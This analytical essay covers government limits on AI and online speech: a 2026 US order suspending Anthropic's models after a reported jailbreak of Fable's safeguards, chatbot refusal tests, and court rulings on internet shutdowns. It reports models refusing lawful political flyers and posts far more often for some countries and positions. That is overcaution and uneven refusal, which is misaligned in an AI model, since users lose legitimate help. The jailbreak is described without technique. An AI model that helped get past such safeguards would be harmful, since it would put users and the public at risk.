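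Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, called the legal framework plausible on its face. It is plausible when applied to the model weights, which some of Anthropic's foreign employees could handle directly. The objections to applying it to ordinary users look stronger than the replies.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued over the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the judge to annul the order and planned to ask for its suspension in the meantime. It argued that Commerce had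 exceeded its statutory powers and that Fable counted as "informational material", which a related sanctions law protects.

Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about the case, the company pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership", which was understandable while it was negotiating to get its models back online.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped the suit by the end of July. Once a disputed measure is gone, a court has nothing left to decide, which lawyers call mootness. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, and Commerce can rely on the same legal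 theory again.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that kept Fable's users from accessing the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. According to Sacks, they wanted Fable back as soon as Anthropic had repaired it. Other officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

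Officials had reasons to be nervous. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it had kept an earlier version from general release because of that danger. In April, unauthorised outsiders had gained access to Mythos. If only filters prevent the public from using such abilities, and one of the company's main investors reports a flaw in those filters, a responsible official may not want to wait for a full technical review. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), had little sympathy for the company's surprise, given how it had advertised its product's dangers: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

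Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's technique had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known and that rival models could also find. It considered the bypass narrow, meaning that the technique opened up one kind of answer and left the other safeguards intact. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. It argued that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

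Anthropic later ran a proper comparison, in which three less capable models found the same flaws as Fable: Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could do the same. Chinese military intelligence would have had little need for Fable to do this, because a Chinese model already could.

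Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

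The two sides were partly judging different things, since Anthropic was assessing what the technique had already exposed and officials were worried about what it might expose next. Amazon's researchers were not trying to do damage, so their harmless demonstration did not prove that the technique was harmless. But after two weeks of joint review, Anthropic reported that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and the government published nothing to contradict this.

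Both accounts agree that Anthropic kept the models online on Friday afternoon, but they differ on how much it knew by then. Officials describe hours of talks that began early that day, while the source at Anthropic describes a deadline with no details. The company later trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It could not have built and tested that classifier in 90 minutes, so of the two options, fixing Fable or withdrawing it, only withdrawal was possible at that stage. Withdrawing Fable temporarily would have inconvenienced users, but the eventual order did that anyway.

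### GPT-5.6 and the "voluntary" framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

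OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was then preparing to release GPT-5.6 and had been showing it to officials for about a month. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies. It had expected to stagger the release but not to have officials approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In practice, OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

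OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public got the model two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" in an interview reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

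Critics on both left and right concluded that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no single step did this. But the Commerce Department had shown what could happen to a company that resisted, and the next company accepted limits it disliked and waited for approval before a full release. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, had reached the same view of the executive order as soon as the president signed it, and wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right.

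Officials supplied some of the best evidence for this argument. One told Axios in June that any future model at Mythos's level would need to go through the administration first. In July, Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. After the licence requirement for Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could use it.

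There is a case for the government's actions. No law obliged OpenAI to wait, the limits lasted only 13 days, and agencies had until August to build the framework that would have replaced such improvised requests. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Days before the order, Anthropic's Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessment found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism.

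"Licensing in practice" still seems a fair description of how the most capable models were treated, at least that summer. A company that needs approval to launch, and knows what may happen if it launches without it, is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. The main difference is that an ordinary licensing law sets out criteria and usually a way to appeal. The administration published no criteria, and it declined to release the framework it reportedly finished in early August.

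That secrecy could make a pretext harder to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other. If the list and the criteria were both secret, outsiders might never find out. Quiet requests, which may also have led to China's exam locks, are even harder to examine.

### What the six signs suggest about motive

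People suspect the June order mainly because of what preceded it. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, a measure that a judge later found unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export control as proof that he had been right to exclude the company. Sacks denied any connection, but he was not a neutral witness either, having accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation.

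The order looks worst on evidence. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the facts behind the alleged risk and the results of any tests on rival models. They offered to hear secret material in a classified meeting, so secrecy alone did not justify withholding it. When a congresswoman asked Kessler in July about Amazon's warning, he said only that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks.

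The legal basis also looks weak. The order cited a statute but stretched it to a new use. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it.

The timing, however, supports the government's case. Officials sent the letter a day after Amazon's warning and, as Sacks had said they would, withdrew it once Anthropic had a fix. If they had mainly wanted to hurt the company, which had confidentially filed to go public, they could have found reasons to keep the models offline through the summer. A sceptic would answer that Amazon's call gave officials the excuse they had been waiting for.

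The order was far too broad for its stated reason. It cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models for dangers at the time. It also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of a different model, Fable, and Mythos 5 was available only to partners that Anthropic had already vetted. Officials may have had a separate worry about Mythos 5, since Semafor reported that they thought one partner was too close to China, but that would only have justified removing that partner.

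Commerce also had milder options. It could have limited the licence requirement to the countries named in its own regulation, or given Anthropic the weekend to work on a fix. Officials did ask Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily before forcing it to, which is more than many governments have done before blocking a platform, but the deadline was very short.

At first only Anthropic faced controls, although GPT-5.5 could reproduce what Amazon had found. Officials said that no other model had reached Mythos's overall level. That answer is coherent, but it does not explain why a fault that revealed nothing special about Mythos should trigger the order. Later that month, the limits on GPT-5.6 showed that officials were willing to hold back a rival's model too. EFF, which fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, could not tell whether the June order was another attempt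 to punish Anthropic or a misguided security measure. Ball, a critic of the decision, had been equally unsure on the first night.

Overreaction seems the most likely explanation. Officials received an alarming report about a technology they had good reason to fear, had little time and no settled procedure, and used the most powerful tool available. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have made them less patient with the company's objections, in which case the motive was mixed. If safety was a pretext, it was a pretext for punishing a company. That would be serious, but it differs from the suspected motives in Russia and Pakistan, where the authorities had an interest in controlling what the public could read and say.

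It is hard to say whether the same officials would have sent the same letter to a company they liked. OpenAI, the nearest comparison, received a request after a month of talks, whereas Anthropic received a deadline and a threat of prosecution. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not yet public, nobody had reported a weakness in its safeguards, and the company agreed to wait. Any of these differences, rather than favouritism, could explain why officials treated OpenAI more gently.

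## What chatbot tests and opinion surveys show

A government can also limit what an AI tool writes without blocking it. In 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini wrote that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had been accused of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. The Indian government accused Google of breaking the law, and for much of that year Google restricted what Gemini could say about Modi. The case appears in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group.

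A restriction like this doesn't show up in counts of bans, and there is often no order for a court to review. Researchers can look for it by sending the same requests to many models and counting the refusals, though a refusal may have nothing to do with any government.

### Flyers and poems about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of this kind that the Board ran in March 2026 on ten commercial models: two each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and one each from Meta and xAI. The Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, normally reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

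The Board used seven requests. Two were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and two were for material that justified or satirised violence. The Board wrote versions of each request for four targets in each of ten places. The targets included the king, a named president, the ruling party and the government as a whole. The Board sent every version five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal. It collected 13,524 of a possible 14,000 answers and attributed the missing ones to technical failures.

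Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws that punish criticism of the authorities. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, classes all five as "not free". The other five places, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table leaves out two of the ten models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini. Their combined refusal rate was higher than that of the other eight, which raises both averages.

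| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia.

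The gap appeared only in requests for criticism. Models refused 41% of opinion questions about both groups and more than 90% of requests involving violence. But when they gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places.

### Law, company policy or training data

The Board could not determine why the models refused, because it saw only their answers. At least three explanations are possible, and they may overlap.

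One possible explanation is that the models reflect foreign laws. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which punishes insults to the monarchy, when it declined to criticise the king. But a model's stated reason for refusing is unreliable evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying its rule covered every political figure "regardless of country", but it did write flyers against Trump.

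The refusals also don't always match the laws. Turkey jails people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against him. Taiwan has no actively enforced law of this kind, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan's dispute with China may have made the subject seem sensitive.

Company policy is the second explanation. Developers may train models to avoid politics, or to avoid helping with anything that could put a user in danger. The second aim can be sincere, since a student in Bangkok could go to prison for carrying the flyer. Risk came up in 57% of the 232 answers that there was no good reason to protest against restrictive authorities, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive ones. But a company that wanted to avoid offending a government could train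 its model to give the same answer. If Google had such a policy, it also applied the policy unevenly, because Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests.

The third explanation is that the models picked up the pattern from their training text. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in which American university researchers asked ChatGPT whether China was a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expected attempts. A state that fills the web with its own views can affect foreign models without intending to. The study doesn't directly explain the Board's results, because the Board used only English.

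Even DeepSeek's results are hard to interpret. Chinese law requires its public chatbot to follow political rules, but DeepSeek-R1 refused no more requests for flyers and poems about restrictive places than Meta's Llama did. The results were clearer on the opinion questions, where DeepSeek-V3 sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the companies' training instructions and their records of government requests, or versions of one model from before and after its safety training. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect a model's answers and to tell users when a model refuses because of a legal restriction, which would have helped Gemini's users in India.

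The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the Board hand-picked only five places for each group. Using a statistical model, it estimates that the odds of a refusal are 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, with a plausible range from 2.75 to 27. The Board also tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off, so people using a chatbot app may get different answers.

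### Fewer refusals on contested topics

Refusals can also become rarer. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has tested models three times on lawful but contested topics. For the first round, reported in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) sent 28 prompts once each to free chatbots in January 2024. In ten prompts, they asked what arguments people make for a position, such as excluding transgender women from women's sports. In the other 18, they asked for a Facebook post defending a position.

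The five chatbots that gave usable results refused about 41% of the prompts. They explained the arguments in 94% of cases but wrote only 39% of the posts requested. Four of the five wrote a post in favour of including transgender women but refused to write one against it. ChatGPT refused eight prompts, while OpenAI's own tool for detecting policy violations flagged only one.

The think tank repeated the test in 2025, and FIRE's article reports that refusals had dropped from more than 40% to about 25%, but those two figures cover different sets of chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt (2025) gives a fairer comparison, limited to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They answered 51% of prompts in the first round and 74% in the second, so their refusals fell from 49% to 26%. When chatbots from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are included, the share answered in 2025 is 85%. The companies had released new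 models between the rounds, so the comparison is between older and newer models.

In October 2025 Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) published a third round, which tested eight newer models with 64 prompts each. Refusals were again lower than in 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral were the most open, and the model from China's Alibaba was the most restrictive on sensitive issues. This round used more prompts and reached the models through programming interfaces instead of websites, so comparisons with the first round are better for showing the direction of change than its exact size.

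Counting refusals misses slanted answers. In 2024 the chatbot Pi was counted as having explained the case against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, although it used 92 of its 147 words to argue against that case. In the second round, DeepSeek responded to questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen only when it could repeat the Chinese Communist Party's position.

The decline suggests that the companies chose much of the early caution and could reverse it. But the first round drew mainly on American controversies, and the large gaps in the Board's later test suggest that progress on those topics does not automatically extend to requests such as a flyer about the king of Thailand.

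### Safety methods in a censor's hands

Developers use the term "alignment" for methods that make a model behave according to chosen values. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that these methods serve whoever chooses the values, including a censor. The paper won an award at a leading machine-learning conference, according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a statement from LMU, the researchers' university in Munich.

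Developers can restrict what a model says at three stages. They can remove material from the training text, which is expensive but has the deepest effect. They can then train the model to prefer some answers and refuse others. Once the model is in use, they can add hidden instructions or filters, which are cheap and easy to change but superficial. All three methods can keep a model from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing a massacre. Journalists saw the third method when the Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal.

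Most governments do not train the leading models, but they can pass laws about what models must refuse. Ball and Hackemann warn that a state could first require models to refuse dangerous content, then extend the definition of dangerous content to include dissent, "possibly under the pretext of 'national security'". Their best-documented example is China, whose rules have openly political aims.

A recent US proposal shows how the problem could arise in a democracy. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy against AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert calls the agency's premise speculative. Customers have an interest in not being misled, but officials who decide which answers are distorted could also use that power against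 answers they merely dislike.

Governments can censor AI without safety research, for example by banning foreign models. Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that better alignment methods may therefore add little to governments' power. But a ban is conspicuous and economically damaging. Russia dropped its plan to ban foreign models after companies objected, though it kept a values test for domestic ones. Filtering lets a government suppress a few subjects while keeping most of a tool's economic benefits, so alignment methods matter most where a ban would be too damaging.

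Ball and Hackemann oppose halting alignment research because unprotected models can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They instead want independent tests for political suppression and enough competing models for people to switch. The Board's results give some support to the idea of competition, since two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, wrote every flyer and poem. Those two also refused the smallest shares of requests involving violence, at 72% and 73%, so a user who switches to escape political refusals may also get weaker safeguards.

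### Public support for limits

Jacob Mchangama, who wrote FIRE's article, runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech and campaigns against broad restrictions on AI. He draws mainly on two surveys. One, by his own think tank, asked people in 33 countries what kinds of content AI should be able to generate. In every country, fewer than half supported content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for deepfakes of politicians did not exceed 38% in any country. Everywhere except Taiwan, at least a plurality wanted governments and companies to regulate AI together.

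In the other, a FIRE poll from May 2025, about 47% of respondents put free speech in politics first, even if that allowed some deceptive content, while 41% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important. 69% were at least moderately worried that the government could use AI rules to suppress criticism of politicians in office. If everyone answered both questions, at least 10% of respondents must have put protection from misinformation first and also worried about such abuse.

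The article doesn't give the sample size or full question wording for either survey, so a six-point difference deserves little weight. The 69% figure combines moderately concerned and extremely concerned people.

According to the article's title, people distrust the regulators, but they can do so for opposite reasons. Mchangama also cites a Pew poll in which nearly six in ten American adults expected the government not to regulate AI adequately. Some of them probably fear too little regulation and might welcome a strict order, whereas someone who fears censorship would want to see the evidence first.

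Public support for limits could make a pretext easier to sustain. A government looking for one has good reason to choose a danger that voters already take seriously, such as political deepfakes. Opponents of the measure would then appear to be defending deepfakes, and legislators might ask fewer questions. This would matter most where officials need public approval, but most governments outside India that have shut down the internet during protests have not publicly acknowledged it.

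The support may not last. People who dislike a kind of content may not accept losing a whole tool, and none of the reported questions was about a chatbot ban. When Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms at once, protests brought the government down within days. The 69% also suggests that many people would be suspicious of a ban from the start.

Opinion surveys can't establish why officials issued an order, and these surveys can't show whether people would recognise a pretext. An experiment could provide better evidence of whether they would. Researchers could describe the same chatbot ban to three randomly assigned groups, giving one group deepfakes as the official reason, another national security and the third no reason. They could then tell half of each group that the chatbot had been answering questions about a minister's corruption. If this information reduced support least in the deepfakes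 group, the AI-risk framing would be helping the government keep public support for the ban.

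## Court rulings on shutdowns and platform bans, and what followed

In January 2019, Zimbabwe's minister for state security told telecom companies to cut off the internet while soldiers and police were putting down protests over a rise in fuel prices. Within a week a High Court judge, Owen Tagu, had set aside the minister's directives, and service returned. People who sue over a shutdown or a platform ban usually wait much longer, and the service is often back before the court rules.

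Outside the United States, governments have lost these cases mainly because no law allowed the restriction, because it reached far beyond its target, or because it was unnecessary or disproportionate. None of the rulings compared here rests on a finding of pretext, and the European Court of Human Rights did not use Article 18, its rule against hidden purposes, in any of them. The cases are therefore better evidence of how to stop an unjustified restriction than of how often governments use a pretext.

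### Orders without a legal basis

The Zimbabwean minister had relied on the Interception of Communications Act, a surveillance law. Tagu found that the president administered the act and had never assigned that task to the minister, so the directives had no legal force. He did not decide whether the same shutdown would have been lawful if the president had signed the directives.

Togo cut off the internet in September 2017 during mass protests against the Gnassingbé family, which had ruled since 1967. Amnesty International's Togolese branch and other claimants sued in the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. The government argued that the protests could have grown into a civil war, but it could not cite any law authorizing the shutdown. In June 2020 the judges accepted that national security can justify restricting the internet, but only under a law with safeguards against abuse.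 They awarded compensation and told Togo to pass such a law.

Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists in the south-east. The government said people were using the platform to undermine the country's "corporate existence". The timing suggests that the deletion at least helped to prompt the ban, although separatist violence was a real problem. When the attorney general called for the prosecution of people who got around the ban, the ECOWAS court issued a temporary order, pending the full hearing, that forbade Nigeria to punish anyone for using Twitter. The government lifted the ban only in January 2022, after Twitter agreed to its conditions. The court declared the ban unlawful six months later.

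Senegal restricted social media and mobile data in the summer of 2023, after supporters of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko protested his conviction. The government cited hateful and subversive messages, and people did die in the unrest. By 2025, Sonko had become prime minister. Rosson and Anthonio note that the ECOWAS court declared the shutdowns unlawful that year, in the fourth such case it had heard since 2020.

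Lack of a legal basis is a convenient ground for striking down an order, because judges then need not decide how dangerous the protests were, a subject on which officials will always claim to know more. But it is also the easiest defect to fix, because the government can pass a statute or get the right signature. A statute would at least give citizens published limits to invoke, which is presumably why the judges wanted one from Togo. Five years after losing the case, Togo slowed the internet during the protests of 2025.

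### Blocking a whole service to reach one page

In June 2009 a Turkish court tried to block one website that it considered insulting to the memory of Atatürk. The site was on Google Sites, a free service for building web pages. The telecommunications directorate told the court that it could block the site only by blocking the entire service, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his academic pages, which had nothing to do with Atatürk. Almost three years later he still could not open them, although prosecutors had dropped the case against the other site's owner.

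In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Yıldırım in December 2012. Turkish law let judges block a publication suspected of certain offences but did not mention blocking a whole hosting service. The Turkish court had also accepted the telecommunications directorate's claim that the whole service had to be blocked, without asking whether a narrower block was possible.

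Turkey had also blocked all of YouTube from May 2008 to October 2010 because of about ten videos. Three legal academics who used the site in their work sued, and in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) the European Court of Human Rights again found that no law allowed a block on the whole site. The court also accepted that ordinary users could bring such a case, since YouTube carried material that the academics could not easily find elsewhere. But in March 2015, before the ruling, the Turkish parliament had amended the law to let officials block an entire site if they cannot block the specific content.

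Many websites can share one numerical address, so blocking that address makes all of them unreachable. In December 2012 Vladimir Kharitonov found that his site about electronic publishing was unreachable because the Russian regulator had blocked the address that the site shared with a collection of cannabis-themed folk tales. He brought a case against Russia, and the European Court ruled in his favour in June 2020. Before that ruling, in April 2018, the regulator used the same method to block millions of addresses in an attempt to block Telegram.

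Nobody had accused these claimants of anything, which gave them an advantage that a banned opposition site would lack. The authorities could not argue that national security required blocking a student's homepage. They could only argue that they had no more precise way to block their targets, and the judges expected them to look for one or leave the innocent sites alone. The judgments did little to restrain Russia, however. The Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and the Court has no jurisdiction over what Russia has done since September of that year.

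### TikTok in New Caledonia

Riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, on 13 May 2024, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Armed groups fought the police and one another, several people died, and prisoners in Nouméa mutinied. The next day the prime minister ordered a block on TikTok, where videos inciting violence were spreading quickly.

French emergency law lets the interior minister block online services that incite or praise terrorism, but the prime minister had ordered a block for other reasons. In *Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net* (2025), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, nevertheless accepted that he had the power to do so. It relied on its own case law, which allows the government to go beyond its normal powers in exceptional circumstances if existing law is not enough. The court required a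 complete block to be indispensable and provisional, and allowed one only if no milder measure is technically possible right away. The block may last only as long as officials need to find a milder measure and put it in place.

The prime minister's order did not meet these conditions. It had no end date and was to last as long as the unrest did, whether or not a milder measure became available. The judges suggested one such measure, blocking only some of TikTok's functions. They annulled the order on 1 April 2025, ten months after access to TikTok was restored, and awarded the claimants €3,000 each towards their costs.

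The claimants had asked for an urgent suspension while the block was in force. The urgent applications judge refused because they had not shown that the ban had immediate and concrete consequences for them, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*. Other social networks and the press were still available. *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia*, by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group and one of the claimants, adds that the judge relied on the government's assurance that the block would soon end. The block ended more than 24 hours after the state of emergency did.

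Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the final ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. This worry is reasonable because parliament had limited this kind of blocking to terrorism, and the judges let the prime minister go further. But the ruling's conditions are strict, and a government that followed them would have to start looking for a narrower measure on the first day. It would also know that a judge hearing an urgent application had already let a two-week block continue to its end.

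### India's Supreme Court and the Kashmir blackout

On 4 August 2019, the day before India's government revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, the authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition for more than two months. She asked the Supreme Court to quash the shutdown orders and restore communications, and Ghulam Nabi Azad, an opposition politician, brought a similar case.

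They first had to find out what the orders were. In October the government still had not given them copies and claimed a privilege to withhold the orders. It eventually produced only eight of the orders on communications. It mainly argued that taking no precautions would have been foolish after decades of cross-border terrorism. It also told the judges that it could not block only social media.

In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court of India set rules for every later internet shutdown in the country. The judges held that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet, so any restriction must be proportionate. Officials must publish every suspension order so that people can read and challenge it. They may not suspend the internet indefinitely, and a review committee must reassess whether each suspension is still proportionate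 within seven working days of the previous review. A complete suspension must be "necessary" and "unavoidable", and the state must consider less intrusive options first.

The judges left it to the authorities to apply these rules in Kashmir, telling them to review all the suspension orders immediately, revoke any that did not comply, and consider restoring government websites, hospital services and limited online banking. They went no further because the state said that public safety was still at risk, and because they did not have all the orders and so did not know which were in force. The government had failed to supply those orders, and this secrecy helped it to keep the blackout in place.

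The judges also had little occasion to consider motive. They noted that the claimants had not accused the state of bad faith. When the government offered the judges intelligence documents that it would not show the other side, Azad's lawyer said the court could assume that such intelligence existed. The court did so and never examined whether the intelligence was good enough. This concession may have been sensible advocacy, since it kept the case on legal ground where the government was weak, but it meant that nobody tested the official reason against the evidence.

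*Supreme Court of India declares internet ban in Jammu and Kashmir unconstitutional* (Global Voices, 2020) quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which thought the ruling was a sound basis for future challenges but did little about the harm Kashmiris had suffered over the previous 158 days. Officials restored access gradually. Four days after the judgment, they allowed some mobile users in five districts to open a list of approved websites at 2G speed, which is far too slow for video. The list grew from 329 sites at the end of January to 1,674 by late February. On 4 March, officials opened the rest of the web but kept mobile phones at 2G.

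During the pandemic, teachers, doctors and journalists' groups went to court for 4G access. The same three Supreme Court of India judges decided their case, *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir*, in May 2020. The claimants suggested keeping the speed restriction only in dangerous areas, or testing faster internet in a few places. The government listed 108 terrorist incidents since the previous August, in which 30 civilians had died, and pointed out that fixed lines had no speed limit. The judges noted that the orders gave no reason why every district needed the restriction. They wrote that the claimants' arguments would "merit consideration" in normal circumstances.

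The judges then referred the matter to a special committee of three senior officials: the national government's home secretary, who chaired it, the communications secretary, and the chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir, whose administration had issued the orders. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court's refusal to lift internet restrictions* objects that the court neither ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional nor gave the claimants a remedy. The court could have insisted on reasons for each district, as its own January ruling required. The violence was serious, and judges are poorly placed to predict where the next attack will come, but insisting on reasons required no such prediction. 4G returned in February 2021, thirteen months after the January ruling.

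### India's shutdowns before and after the ruling

Access Now's annual reports gave these totals for India when they first appeared:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 121 | 109 | 106 | 84 | 116 | 84 | 65 |

The number of shutdowns in India in 2025 was about half that of 2019, but the regional figures make it hard to credit the Supreme Court's ruling for the fall. According to Scroll's *54 of 127 internet shutdowns in India in last three years*, 85 of the 106 shutdowns in 2021 were in Jammu and Kashmir, where the government called them counterterrorism measures. Access Now counted 12 there in 2024. In the rest of India the number rose from 21 to 72 over the same three years, although the ruling bound every state. Some of that rise came from ethnic violence in the north-eastern state of Manipur, for which the Court was not to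 blame. Equally, if the army in Kashmir was fighting fewer gun battles, shutdowns there would have fallen even without the ruling.

A better test is whether officials carried out the specific duties, and most did not publish their orders. Human Rights Watch's *India Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023) describes a study with the Internet Freedom Foundation that found 127 shutdowns outside Jammu and Kashmir in the three years after the ruling. Eleven of the 18 states responsible had not published their orders, and many of the published orders did not explain the risk to public safety. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Meghalaya stays without internet for three days* reports that the state's home department, replying to an information request, said it did not know about the judgment. Almost a year later, it cut off the internet again and still did not publish the order.

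The government did write some of the duties into law. Rules in force since November 2024 require officials to publish reasoned orders and limit each suspension to 15 days. *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act*, by SFLC.in, a legal services organisation that also sues over shutdowns, examined orders from 2025 and early 2026. Several states were still citing the repealed rules, and a police superintendent in Bihar cited no law at all. In Assam, officials suspended the internet "until further orders", which both the new rules and the Supreme Court forbid. Most states did set an end date, so the duty to limit suspensions seems to have had more effect than the duty to publish. But an end date restricts officials little, because they can issue another order when it passes.

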